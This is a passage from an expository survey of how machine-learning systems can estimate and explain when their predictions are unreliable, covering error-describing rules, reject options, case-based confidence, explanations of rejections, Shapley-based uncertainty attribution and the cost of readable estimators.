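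ViLBERT gave wrong answers to 82.7% of "what" questions containing the word "letter" and to 90.7% of "what time" questions about pictures containing a clock. Developers can use these rules to see what the model needs to learn. When a question matched one of 40 such rules, Gao and colleagues sent it to a model designed to read text in pictures. Overall accuracy rose only from 69.64% to 69.82%, partly because 3.86% of questions matched.

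Some rules revealed faults in the marking. Asked where the apple was, ViLBERT answered "table" and was marked wrong because the expected answer was "on desk". An opaque error predictor trained on the same marks could learn to predict errors on such questions, and its users might never discover that the marking was at fault.

For ViLBERT, 404 rules covered only 14.1% of the errors. For RoBERTa, a model that answered common-sense questions, 81 rules covered 60.8% of the errors, but many of those rules probably rest on very few cases. The published percentages are consistent with 283 errors in total, of which the rules covered 172, or about two per rule. One rule with a 100% error rate appears to cover just three errors. If a quarter of all answers are wrong, three answers picked at random will all be wrong about 1.6% of the time, so a search through hundreds of words will find such groups by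 chance. Gao and colleagues checked their rules on a tenth of the data, but for RoBERTa that tenth would have contained only about 28 errors.

Some of the rules also need information that is missing for a new case. One gives RoBERTa a 70% error rate when the correct answer, rather than RoBERTa's own, contains an American state. This can help a developer study past mistakes, but it can't estimate the reliability of a new answer because the correct answer isn't known yet.

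### Attention rules

Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors*, use readable descriptions of errors to choose which predictions to check. Their method takes up to three features at a time and trains a decision tree to predict whether the classifier is right. Each branch that ends in an unusually high error rate becomes a *slice*, such as people with 10 to 13 years' work experience. An *attention rule* is a selection of slices, and a budget limits the share of cases the rule can flag. The most successful version builds the rule by repeatedly adding the slice with the highest ratio of new errors to new correct predictions.

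In their example of 1,000 cases with 50 errors, the rule flags 37 cases with a budget of 5%, and 13 of them are errors. With a budget of 10%, it flags 99 cases, and 21 are errors. The larger budget adds 62 cases but only 8 errors, an error rate of 13%. If checking a case costs a fifth as much as an error, the smaller budget is better under Chow's rule, because the error rate is above 20% among the first 37 cases (35%) and below it among the extra 62.

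Ackerman and colleagues tested the method on random forests with four public datasets. On three, the slice-based methods had a better overall score than a cut-off on the forest's own confidence. However, 60% of that score depended on errors caught in the same data the methods had used to find the slices. The forest's confidence had no such advantage, so the comparison favours the slices.

Every slice also had to pass a statistical test at the 1% level. If the method tested 5,000 slices with no real connection to errors, about 50 would still pass. In practice, several thousand slices can pass, and Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that people can read each one but probably not all of them together.

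### Rules for where predictions are safe

Rules can instead describe a *safety region*, where errors are rare. A hospital might keep predictions only for patients aged 40 to 70 with normal kidney function. It would then withhold predictions for new kinds of patient outside this tested range, whereas a list of error rules would let them through unless they matched a known pattern of errors.

The binomial bound from Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure can give an upper limit on the error rate in such a region. If the region contains 300 held-out cases and no errors, the true error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. That holds only if the hospital chose the region before looking at those cases. If it picked the best of 1,000 candidate regions on the same data, it should divide the permitted 5% chance of failure by 1,000, which raises the bound to about 3.2%. Users need to know how many rules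 were tried, because even a short, readable rule doesn't show this.

### A decision tree that diagnoses errors

*Why is the prediction wrong?* (Zhou, Blanchart and colleagues, 2023) trains a decision tree to sort cases into three groups: correctly classified, wrong because the classifier is too simple, and wrong because the classes overlap. The tree uses features of the case's neighbourhood, such as the classifier's accuracy and confidence there and the average distances to cases of the same class and of the other class. Risk Advisor's probability of error can be high for both kinds of wrong prediction, so it doesn't distinguish them.

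On the sheet of red and blue dots, a blue dot in the pocket on the red side has mostly blue neighbours, and the classifier gets most of them wrong. This suggests the classifier is too simple. A dot in the mixed strip has neighbours of both colours, which suggests the classes overlap. A person can follow the branches of the tree and compare each feature with the past cases.

The cause of a real error is often unknown, so Zhou and colleagues created errors with known causes. They repeatedly removed cases that strong classifiers got wrong, until accuracy on the rest was about 99.9%. They then weakened the classifier to create one kind of error and removed important information from the data to create the other. The tree diagnosed the errors correctly more than 80% of the time and also worked on datasets and classifiers other than those it was trained on. It isn't clear how well these artificial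 errors represent real ones, and the method covers only two-class problems.

Like some of Gao and colleagues' rules, the tree uses features that depend on a case's true class. People can therefore use it to diagnose a known error, but to assess a new prediction they would have to substitute the predicted class. The tree's output could then be misleading precisely when the prediction is wrong.

### Comparison with past cases

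In 2018, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, in *ICM*, proposed a certainty measure that people without training in machine learning could understand. They developed it for operators who supervise a ship's automatic positioning system. van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, turned the idea into a general framework with four requirements:

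- accuracy: confidence is high for correct predictions and low for wrong ones
- predictability: confidence rises with evidence for a prediction and falls with evidence against it
- transparency: users can understand the algorithm
- explainability: users can get a reason for a single value

Transparency here refers to the mechanism, and explainability refers to the reason. None of the four requires a score of 0.8 to correspond to a known error rate.

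The measure gives each similar past case a weight w, which is larger for closer cases. It then calculates

confidence = (total weight of cases in the predicted class − total weight of the others) / total weight of all the cases.

The result ranges from −1 to 1. One common weight is w = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance to the past case and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

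Suppose a classifier predicts "ill" for a patient. Of three similar past patients, one was ill, at a distance of 1, and two were healthy, each at a distance of 2. With σ = 1, the weights are 0.61 for the ill patient and 0.14 for each healthy one, so the confidence is (0.61 − 0.27)/0.88 ≈ 0.38. With σ = 2, the weights are 0.88 and 0.61, and the confidence falls to about −0.16, which means the same three patients now count against the prediction. A doctor can follow both calculations but can't tell from the patients' records alone which σ is right.

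The 2018 version divides the supporting weight by the total weight, which gives 0.69 instead of 0.38 when σ = 1. Both numbers come from the same evidence, and neither is the probability that the prediction is correct. The 2020 paper nevertheless suggests an explanation that begins by telling users how confident the system is, so a user might well read 0.38 as a 38% chance of being right. Correia and colleagues adapted this measure for their hospital benchmark.

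Like the trust score, the formula is a ratio, so it does not detect when a new patient is unlike the earlier ones. If the three nearest patients were all ill, the confidence in "ill" is 1, even if all three are very different from the new patient. The formula measures only whether a weighted vote of the neighbours agrees with the classifier, and does not use the classifier's record on those patients.

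### What the accuracy tests measured

In the 2020 tests, van der Waa and colleagues counted a confidence value as accurate if it was at least zero for a correct prediction or negative for a wrong one. They found that their measure did as well as the confidence of three classifiers on handwritten digits and heart-disease data.

This is a weak test, because a measure can match the score of the classifier's own confidence without being able to detect errors. Confidence is never negative, so the test counted it as accurate for a wrong prediction only if it was zero. But the highest class probability can't be zero, because the probabilities add up to 1. Applied literally, this scoring gives confidence no credit for doubting a wrong prediction, so its score equals the classifier's accuracy, which on the digits is between 97% and 99%. Any measure that is always positive would get the same score.

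In the more informative 2018 comparison, van der Waa and colleagues tested their measure against a logistic regression that predicts errors from the gap between the two highest class probabilities. Their measure was more accurate on four artificial datasets and on simulated data from the ship system, and the regression behaved erratically far from the training data. But they again scored only whether each value fell on the correct side of a cut-off. In the ship simulation, the neural network was right 96.59% of the time, and the 2020 paper reports 87% accuracy for the confidence measure in the same application. If the network was similarly accurate in the 2020 evaluation, always trusting it would have been right more often than using the measure.

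On the ship data, the measure needed only about 20 stored cases to work well, few enough for an operator to look through all of them. It can also adapt by replacing old cases with new ones. After an abrupt change in artificial data, it did nearly as well as the confidence of a random forest that was retrained after every case. Adapting the measure this way requires the true classes of recent cases, which a hospital may not have for months.

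### What users understood and preferred

Van der Waa and colleagues interviewed several ship operators about three confidence measures: a neural network's class probability, a rescaled probability, and the researchers' own measure, which uses a comparison with past cases. The operators received a plain description of each measure and explained it in their own words. They understood the researchers' measure best but preferred the network's probability. They considered their work complicated and expected a good confidence measure to be complicated too.

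When the operators saw realistic examples, they generally preferred explanations based on past cases. They also found it easier to work out how a measure based on past cases would explain new situations. Some said their ideal measure would combine past cases with the network's probability, because they thought past cases alone were too simple to be accurate. An estimator can therefore be readable without being trusted. The interviews did not test whether the operators made better decisions.

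A separate online survey asked 40 people to imagine a self-driving car that recommended when to turn on automatic driving. They rated their past experience with the car's advice as more important than understanding its algorithm. They also preferred a general summary of past experience to one that included a specific occasion when the advice had been wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that this preference could be confirmation bias and argue that explanations should include contrary cases even if users don't ask for them. For example, a doctor using a medical system may most need to see the cases of similar patients who did not have the predicted disease.

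### How readability can fail

A long list of rules may still give a clear reason for withholding a prediction. If one of ViLBERT's 404 rules matches a question about a clock, the user only has to read that rule to see why the system withheld its prediction. It is much harder to see why the system kept a prediction, because the user would have to check that none of the 404 rules matches. Few people could predict how the whole list would behave.

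A short rule can also fail if its conditions can't be checked, as with some features of the language-model estimators. The condition "the picture contains a clock" comes from a neural network, but a user can look at the picture and correct a mistake. The user has no similar way to check "the second network disagrees".

Van der Waa and colleagues accept that when an estimator compares a new case with past ones, a learned measure of similarity may be more accurate, especially for images, but they say it makes the estimator less transparent and less predictable. In the 2018 paper, they also warn that a distance people understand may not match the structure of the data, and the estimates will then be poor. A doctor may understand why two patients count as similar and still get a bad estimate, because the measurements that make them similar have little to do with the disease.

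## Can an opaque estimator be explained afterwards?

People can probe an estimator that is too complex to read by changing the input and recording how the score changes. They can then explain to a doctor, for example, why one case scored low. This *after-the-fact explanation* leaves the estimator's mechanism opaque, and someone must still check what the score means against labelled cases.

### Fitting a tree around one rejected case

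Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, explain a rejection in four steps:

1. Create artificial cases close to the rejected one.
2. Submit each of them to the system and record whether it rejects them.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts "rejected" or "kept" from the features.
4. Read off the features that matter most in the tree, or find the smallest change to the original case that would make the tree predict "kept".

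The smallest change to the input that would reverse the system's decision is called a *counterfactual*. Suppose the system rejects the prediction for a 60-year-old patient with a creatinine level of 3.0. It also rejects the predictions for most similar artificial patients with levels above 2.4 and keeps most of the others, whatever the patients' age. A decision tree fitted to these decisions then splits at 2.4. Its most important feature is creatinine, and the counterfactual is "with a creatinine level of 2.4, the system would have kept the prediction". The doctor might then repeat the blood test.

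The method works with any classifier and any reject option, including a closed service, because it needs only the system's responses. However, each explanation takes many queries, and a case may have several counterfactuals. If a lower age would also have changed the outcome, a doctor who is told only about creatinine gets an incomplete explanation.

Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Even if*, propose explaining a rejection with *semifactuals*, which describe a change that would not have prevented it, such as "even if the level had been 2.6, the system would still have rejected this case". Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2023), in *I do not know! but why?*, develop explanations based on examples.

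### Can the explanations find planted noise?

To test the tree method, Artelt and colleagues added random noise to 30% of the features in four datasets. They selected the cases that the system rejected only after this change, then counted how many of the noisy features each explanation included. They used three kinds of classifier, with a conformal score as the reject rule. On average, feature importances included between 18% and 58% of the noisy features, depending on the dataset and classifier, and counterfactuals included between 4% and 50%.

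The table gives the results for a nearest-neighbour classifier. The "random choice" column shows what an explanation of the same length would recover if its features were chosen at random. This column is only a rough guide, because the explanation lengths come from a separate test without added noise.

| Data | Number of features | Features named by importances | Random choice | Importances | Counterfactuals |
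|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 4.5 | 35% | 53% | 28% |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 5.1 | 17% | 50% | 23% |
| Prenatal screening | 18 | 3.9 | 22% | 56% | 36% |
| Liver fibrosis | 12 | 5.2 | 43% | 30% | 4% |

A correct explanation can have low recovery. Counterfactuals are meant to be short, and in the test without noise they changed only about one feature on average. On the wine data, the noise affected about four features, so a counterfactual that names one of them can recover only about a quarter. The explanation is still correct if noise in that one feature was enough to cause the rejection.

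Artelt and colleagues' second reason is that the tree may not be sensitive enough to the noise. The fibrosis results suggest a more basic failure. The tree was supposed to explain the system's decisions, but even in the test without noise, it predicted "rejected" for only 31% of the fibrosis patients whom the system had rejected.

### Exact counterfactuals for prototype classifiers

If the classifier has a simple enough form, its rejections can be explained without sampling. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, calculate counterfactuals for classifiers that store a few typical cases, called prototypes, and give each new case the class of the nearest one. One of their three reject options uses the score

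(d₋ − d₊) / (d₋ + d₊),

where d₊ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype and d₋ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of another class. The score is 0 when the two are equally close.

Suppose there is one measurement, with a "healthy" prototype at 0 and an "ill" prototype at 10, and the system rejects scores below 0.5. A patient at 4 has squared distances of 16 and 36, so the score is (36 − 16)/(36 + 16) ≈ 0.38 and the system rejects the case. The score reaches 0.5 when the measurement is about 3.66, which is the exact counterfactual because no smaller change would be enough. With many measurements, the method finds the smallest total change by solving a series of standard optimisation problems. For a reject option based on class probabilities, the method uses an approximation. It guarantees that the system would accept the changed case, but a smaller change might also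 have worked.

They repeated the test with added noise. The table shows the results for the breast cancer data, where the noise affected nine of the 30 features. The lengths again come from cases without added noise.

| Type of counterfactual | Features changed | Disturbed features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, distance to the class boundary | 4.2 | 45% |
| Exact, relative similarity (the score above) | 12.7 | 99% |
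| Approximate, class probability | 26.0 | 100% |
| Nearest training case that the system keeps | 30.0 | 100% |

The last row is a simple baseline that replaces the rejected case with a real one. It recovers all the noise because it changes every feature, so it tells a doctor almost nothing. In the first row, an average of 4.2 features can cover at most 47% of nine, so 45% is nearly the maximum for explanations of that length. Recovery rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the explanations are.

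### Minimum-size logical explanations

A logical, or *abductive*, explanation lists feature values that guarantee the decision whatever the other features are, whereas a counterfactual describes what would have changed the decision. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) calculates the shortest such list for linear models, whose score is a weighted sum of the features. The model predicts one class if the score is above an upper threshold and the other if it is below a lower threshold, and it rejects the input if the score is in between.

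A set of feature values E explains a rejection if the score stays between the thresholds when the values in E are fixed and every other feature is free to vary over its whole range. It is a *minimum-size* explanation if no smaller set explains the rejection. Checking a set requires only the lowest and highest scores that the free features allow. A free feature with a positive weight makes its lowest contribution at the bottom of its range and its highest at the top, and a feature with a negative weight does the opposite.

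Suppose a model scores breast lumps with three features, each scaled from 0 to 1:

score = 6 × size − 4 × smoothness + age − 1.

The model predicts "malignant" for scores above 1.5 and "benign" for scores below −1.5. A patient with a value of 0.5 for all three features has a score of 0.5, so the model rejects the case.

| Values fixed at 0.5 | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score | Always rejected? |
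|---|---|---|---|
| Size | −2 | 3 | No |
| Smoothness | −3 | 4 | No |
| Age | −4.5 | 5.5 | No |
| Size and age | −1.5 | 2.5 | No |
| Smoothness and age | −2.5 | 3.5 | No |
| Size and smoothness | 0 | 1 | Yes |

No single value is enough to guarantee rejection, so the smallest explanation is "size 0.5 and smoothness 0.5". The model would reject any patient with those two values, whatever their age, because the evidence conflicts. The size value adds 3 points towards "malignant" and the smoothness value subtracts 2.

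With many features, checking every set would take too long, so Fernandes and Rocha use an integer program, a standard method for optimising yes-or-no choices. They compared it with Anchors, which samples artificial cases to find a short rule that gives the same decision at least 95% of the time. For rejected emails in a spam dataset with 57 features, the guaranteed explanations averaged 44 features and the Anchors rules two. For one handwritten digit, the guaranteed explanation needed 417 of 784 pixels, which few people could make sense of.

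Explanations of rejections were longer than explanations of predictions on seven of the ten datasets. Fernandes and Rocha suggest this is because a rejection must stay between two thresholds, while a prediction only has to stay on one side of a single threshold. The definition also lets free features take unrealistic combinations of values, such as an adult's height with a child's weight, so an explanation may need extra features to rule out cases that would never occur.

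One result on the heart disease data conflicts with the guarantee that the minimum-size method finds the smallest sufficient sets. For rejected patients, its sets averaged 6.84 features, while those from an older method that doesn't minimise size averaged 6.61. If both methods explained the same patients, at least one program must have departed from the definition, perhaps because of rounding.

The larger problem is that the guarantee applies to a linear model with two thresholds, which is already fairly readable, but not to less readable models that need it more, such as a network or a forest of 1,000 trees. Fernandes and Rocha suggest approximating a complex model with a local linear one and explaining the approximation. The guarantee would then cover only the approximation, which might differ from the complex model.

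### Dividing uncertainty among features

Another approach explains a score, rather than a yes-or-no rejection, by dividing it among the features. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, do this by averaging how much each feature changes the score when it is added to every possible set of other features. They usually explain a prediction, but *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) uses them to explain the entropy of a model's predicted probabilities.

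They show why this matters with an example in which feature X sets an outcome's average and feature Z sets how widely the outcome varies around it. An ordinary Shapley explanation attributes the prediction entirely to X, even though Z determines how far anyone should trust it.

Let v(S) be the average entropy when the features in S keep the patient's values and the others vary as they do in the data. With d features in total, the share of feature j is

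Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S with j) − v(S)],

summed over all sets S that leave out j. Suppose a model uses only smoking and age. Its average entropy is 0.5 over all patients, 0.7 with this patient's smoking status fixed, 0.6 with their age fixed, and 0.9 with both fixed. Smoking adds 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is 0.25. The share of age is the average of 0.1 and 0.2, or 0.15. Together they account for the whole difference of 0.4 between this patient and the average.

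The calculation needs the model's probabilities but no labels. In one test, Watson and colleagues disturbed one feature in each of four small datasets, and the method gave that feature large positive or negative shares. In another, five of ten features affected only how much an outcome varied. The method ranked those five above the rest with an AUROC of 0.68 even when half of the data were missing. It can also be applied to text, and in one film review it attributed much of the uncertainty to the sentence "This is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained".

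The same method can divide the aleatoric and epistemic parts of the entropy separately. Risk Advisor estimates both parts but doesn't identify the measurements behind them, which this method could do.

In *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026) point out that a feature can change how a model's outputs depend on each other without changing the uncertainty of any one output. Suppose a model predicts two coin tosses, and a feature determines whether the coins are independent or always match. Each coin has an entropy of 1 bit either way, but the pair has an entropy of 2 bits if the coins are independent and 1 bit if they match. Explaining each coin's entropy separately therefore gives the feature a share of zero.

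Koenen and colleagues therefore calculate shares for each output alone, for each output given the earlier ones, and for all outputs together. In a test on artificial data, a feature that controlled only the correlation between four outputs had a share of zero when each output was taken alone, but the largest negative share when the earlier outputs were given. A classifier that returns one label needs only the first calculation.

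Shapley values have well-known weaknesses. They depend on how the features that are not fixed are allowed to vary, and some of the resulting combinations may be unrealistic. Watson and colleagues also cite work showing that an important feature can get a small share and an unimportant one a large share. Exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows, so most software uses a sample of the possible feature sets.

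Entropy is also low when a model is confidently wrong, as it may be about the dot in the far corner of the graph paper. The shares would then explain the model's confidence but give no reason to doubt it. In such cases, it is better to explain an error predictor's score, provided the predictor has detected the problem.

### Explaining an error predictor with its own score

*Error Detection for Multimodal Classification* (Bonnier, 2025) does this with an error predictor called EDIP, for classifiers that combine text with tables or images. EDIP is a random forest trained on held-out cases marked right or wrong. It sorts a new case into groups of held-out cases and averages their error rates. Its inputs include the classifier's internal representation, so it isn't model-agnostic.

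To explain a score, Bonnier calculates a Shapley value for each word and table entry:

1. Pick a random held-out case and a random set of the other features.
2. In the new case, replace the table entries in that set with the held-out case's values, and blank out the words in the set that the held-out case does not contain.
3. Calculate EDIP's probability of error.
4. Replace or blank out the feature of interest in the same way, and calculate the probability again.
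5. Repeat with new random choices and average the differences.

In one example, a customer gave a shirt five stars in a warm review, but called its colour odd and said it "looks strange with jeans". The classifier predicted four stars. EDIP put the probability of error at 71%, and the features that raised it included the words "strange" and "but" and the customer's age of 26. A reader can see how the two words might have misled the classifier. The effect of age is harder to interpret, because the explanation doesn't show what went wrong with other customers of that age.

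EDIP had a higher AUROC than all nine other methods in 15 of 26 combinations of dataset and classifier. Its advantage over the classifier's own confidence averaged only about 0.014, so its main attraction may be that it estimates a probability of error, which can then be explained.

Bonnier checks an explanation by comparing it with others. Two ways of calculating Shapley values for EDIP's score gave results with a correlation of 0.84 for the shirt and 0.68 for a wine that the classifier had mislabelled. For the entropy of a group of networks, the correlations were only 0.38 and 0.42. Both methods are supposed to approximate the same quantity, so at least one of them must have been inaccurate there. High agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy, because both methods blank out words and could make the same mistake on the unnatural sentences that result.

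### Rejecting a prediction because its explanation is poor

Explanations can also be used to decide which predictions to reject. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) argue that a model should reject its base classifier's prediction if it can't explain that prediction well. Artelt and colleagues instead explain why a prediction was rejected.

The two kinds of rejection can disagree. Suppose a classifier correctly predicts a tumour, but mainly because the scan came from a cancer ward. A good error predictor may keep that prediction, while a rule based on explanations would withhold it. The reverse could happen with a wrong prediction that has a plausible explanation.

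Stradiotti and colleagues trained a model called REX to predict whether an explanation is good. Its inputs are each feature's share in the explanation and measures of how faithful and stable the explanation is. In their main test with people, five participants rated the explanation of each of 1,050 football shots' predicted chance of scoring. REX separated good explanations from poor ones with an AUROC of 0.64. The classifier's confidence scored 0.46 and a measure of novelty scored 0.39, so neither could have replaced REX.

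REX did better on five datasets with simulated judgements, where its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. But those judgements depended partly on the same measures of faithfulness and stability that REX received as inputs, so the football result is a better guide. REX does not estimate the probability of error, and Stradiotti and colleagues suggest combining it with an ordinary reject option.

### The explanation can be wrong too

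An after-the-fact explanation based on sampling is a third model, alongside the classifier and the estimator. It can misrepresent the estimator, just as the estimator can be wrong about the classifier. If the explanation's decision tree splits on creatinine but the estimator responded to age, the doctor will repeat the wrong test. Fernandes and Rocha warn that unfaithful explanations can give people false confidence. A readable estimator avoids this risk because people can follow its computation directly.

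The defence is that developers can measure *fidelity*, how closely an explanation matches the estimator. This is easier than testing the estimator because it doesn't require confirmed diagnoses. Developers can generate artificial cases similar to the patient's, submit them to both the estimator and the tree, and count how often the two agree. Checking a counterfactual takes only one query. If the tree predicts that the system would keep the case with a creatinine level of 2.4, anyone with access can submit that case to find out. Artelt and colleagues report how often the tree agreed with the system about the original case, but not how often the system would have kept the changed one.

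High agreement can still be misleading. Suppose the system rejects 184 of 200 new cases near the patient and keeps 16. The tree matches the system on 182 of the rejected cases but only 8 of the kept ones. Overall agreement is 95%, but a rule that always predicted "rejected" would reach 92%. The kept cases are the ones that matter for a counterfactual, and the tree does no better than random guessing on them.

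Something like this may have happened with the random forest on the breast-cancer data. In the test without noise, the tree agreed with every rejection, yet its counterfactuals changed only 0.52 features on average, so some must have changed nothing. One likely reason is that the system rejected all the artificial cases around some patients, which left the tree with nothing to learn. In the test with noise, the importances recovered only 18% of the disturbed features, the lowest figure of all. Anchors had a similar problem with rejected digits, where its rules contained no pixels. According to Fernandes and Rocha, an empty rule can meet the 95% target when one decision is common enough. Studies should therefore report fidelity separately for kept and rejected cases, along with the result for a rule that always gives the same answer.

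The result also depends on which artificial cases count as close. A tree may match the estimator well for small changes to a patient's measurements and badly for larger ones, so the test should cover changes as large as those in the explanation.

Even perfect fidelity shows only that the explanation matches the estimator. Suppose an estimator rates every scan from one machine as unreliable because a few errors in its training data happened to come from that machine. A faithful explanation will identify the machine as the reason, which the doctor can then question. An explanation based on the shape of the tumour would seem more plausible but would hide the mistake.

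## What does a readable estimator cost, and what do its users gain?

A readable estimator has to describe the base classifier's errors briefly, but training tends to remove the errors that are easy to describe. Suppose a two-class classifier misclassifies 60% of patients over 80. Reversing its answers would cut the error rate for that group to 40%, and a good training procedure makes such corrections. The errors that remain should therefore be scattered and irregular. A network or a large forest can learn irregular patterns, so it should find more of these errors than a short list of rules can.

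In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, an estimator flagged 200 predictions for checking, which included 70 of the 100 errors. If a readable estimator flagged only 60 errors with the same number of checks, 40 of the 800 kept predictions would be wrong, a rate of 5% instead of 3.75%. At €500 per error, the 10 extra errors would put the cost of readability at €5,000 for every 1,000 cases.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a region can be easy to describe even if the individual errors in it are unpredictable. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 30% of patients with creatinine levels between 1.8 and 2.4, where healthy and ill patients overlap. Reversing its answers there would raise the error rate to 70%, so training leaves the errors in place. A one-line rule still describes the region, and if nothing else in the records separates the two groups, no estimator could pick out the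 errors more precisely.

Classifiers with many possible answers can also make errors that are easy to describe but hard to correct. A few rules can describe ViLBERT's poor answers to questions about text in pictures, but knowing that an answer is probably wrong isn't enough to find the right one. A readable estimator should therefore lose the most accuracy when the classifier's boundary is slightly wrong in many small places.

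### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it "a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". The claim is mainly about structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning, such as age or blood pressure). On such data, logistic regression and short rule lists often predict about as well as forests and neural networks.

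One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a secret commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 entries per person, but three rules based on age and number of past crimes are equally accurate. Longer forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one.

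Readability can raise accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. But engineers could read the simple models and point out problems in the data, and fixing these problems improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why the differences are often so small. The *Rashomon effect* is the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. Noise in the outcomes leads to it, and then to simple models, as follows:

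1. Noise makes a model's measured performance vary more from one sample to the next.
2. Complex models fit some of these chance variations and do worse on new cases.
3. Analysts respond by choosing from a simpler family of models, a larger share of which perform about as well as the best one.
4. Simple models can often approximate complex ones, so at least one of the good models is likely to be readable.

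*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) develops the theory behind these steps. For one type of linear regression, it proves that adding noise to the features increases the share of models that do nearly as well as the best.

Rudin calls a model "simple" if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper. This includes optimised decision trees and additive models, which fit a separate curve to each feature and add up the results. Comparisons with linear models or the tree algorithms of the 1980s therefore exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Rudin also accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker when the input determines the answer, as it does when the question is whether a photograph contains a chair. Complex neural networks dominate on problems of this kind.

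In recent measurements, readable classifiers performed slightly worse than opaque ones. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the best opaque model had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tests readable rules for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. The rules handled 93.5% of the organs, and the system's average decision cost was 9.1% higher than that of XGBoost, a boosted-tree model. Most of the increase came from the less certain decisions, with essentially none from the more certain ones. A readable reliability estimator may likewise do worse mainly on uncertain cases, which matter most in reliability estimation.

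### Does the argument carry over to estimators?

Rudin's argument should apply at least as well to estimators as to classifiers when the data are tabular and the classes overlap. Two patients with identical records get the same prediction, which may be right for one and wrong for the other, so the "right" and "wrong" labels used to fit an estimator are noisy too. There are also few errors to learn from. Gogulapati, for example, had 76 for fitting error predictors, and a flexible estimator can easily fit chance patterns in so small a sample.

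With images, by contrast, a fixed classifier's answer to a given photograph is always right or always wrong. Because the right-or-wrong marks contain no noise, a flexible estimator with enough examples could in principle learn patterns that no short rule captures.

However, noise depends on what the estimator receives. If it gets only ten summary features instead of the full photograph, two photographs with the same ten values may have different marks. Rudin's argument then applies again, but only to the last step, where a model turns the features into a score. At that step, a logistic regression should be almost as accurate as a forest. But replacing the photograph with ten readable features could make the estimator much less accurate, because the features may leave out whatever made the classifier fail.

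Rudin's condition that the columns be meaningful is also harder to meet. Doctors chose the columns of a medical table because they help diagnose the disease, but those columns may not help explain when a particular program gets the diagnosis wrong.

### What a fair test would hold constant

To measure how much performance an estimator loses by being readable, researchers would need to keep the base classifier, features and error marks the same and change only the estimator's form. They would also need to tune each estimator with equal care and compare them at the same coverage. Most published comparisons change several things at once. Pinocchio, for example, did much better than a logistic regression on stated confidence and answer length, but it also took the whole question and answer as input, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the regression's readable form.

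The comparison by Mbacke and colleagues is much fairer, because their logistic regression and random forest used the same 44 features and the same marks. AUROC differed by only 0.004 on average, which fits the prediction that the last step matters little. But a logistic regression with 44 features is much harder to read than a short rule list.

Gao and colleagues also came close to changing only the estimator's form. They compared their rule learner with a decision tree, a logistic regression, a clustering method and a neural network with two hidden layers. All five learned to predict the errors of ViLBERT and RoBERTa from the same features. For each method, they plotted the share of flagged answers that were wrong against the share of errors it caught.

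When the methods flagged only the answers most likely to be wrong, the rules were competitive with all the others, including the network. The tree and the clustering method were less precise. But the rules could not catch a large share of the errors, partly because the learner was designed to discard any rule that was right less than 60% of the time. The rules also treat all unmatched answers alike, while a network can still rank them.

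That limitation matters a great deal for a reject option. Suppose rules flag 18 of 1,000 predictions and catch 14 of the 100 errors, roughly the share that the rules for ViLBERT covered. Rejecting the flagged predictions lowers the error rate among the rest only from 10% to 8.8%, even though more than three-quarters of the flagged predictions are wrong. Gao and colleagues argue that precision matters more than coverage when the goal is to study a model's weaknesses. Their result supports rules only for that purpose, because some of the features came from the correct answers, which a reject option would not have.

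### Named sub-questions or anonymous paraphrases?

Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, kept the form constant and varied whether the features had individual meanings. They used nine language models and three sets of yes-or-no tasks: BoolQ (questions about a passage), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) and PubMedQA (biomedical questions). They excluded two combinations of model and dataset because the output was unusable, which left 25.

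For the readable version, they wrote ten sub-questions for each dataset. On MNLI, for example, one was how much the wording of the two sentences overlapped. The language model answered each sub-question with a score from 0 to 1 and a short reason. For the other version, they asked the original question in ten different wordings and recorded the model's confidence each time. These ten numbers have no separate meanings. In both versions, a logistic regression combined the ten numbers into a probability of "yes".

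The table gives the average of their published results for each dataset. PR-AUC measures how well a score separates the cases whose true answer is "yes" from the rest. It is 1 for a perfect score and would be between 0.62 and 0.66 for a random one on these data.

| Dataset | Stated confidence, one call | Named sub-questions, ten calls | Paraphrases, ten calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.930 | 0.857 | 0.928 |
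| MNLI | 0.917 | 0.912 | 0.939 |
| PubMedQA | 0.910 | 0.835 | 0.890 |

The sub-questions did worse than the paraphrases in 20 of the 25 combinations, better in four and equally well in one. The median loss was 0.025, but the average was 0.049 because a few losses were very large. For GPT-4.1-mini on PubMedQA, the paraphrases scored 0.960 and the sub-questions 0.667, which is close to random. Using readable features therefore usually lowered the score only modestly, but it risked complete failure, which a developer would need labelled cases to discover.

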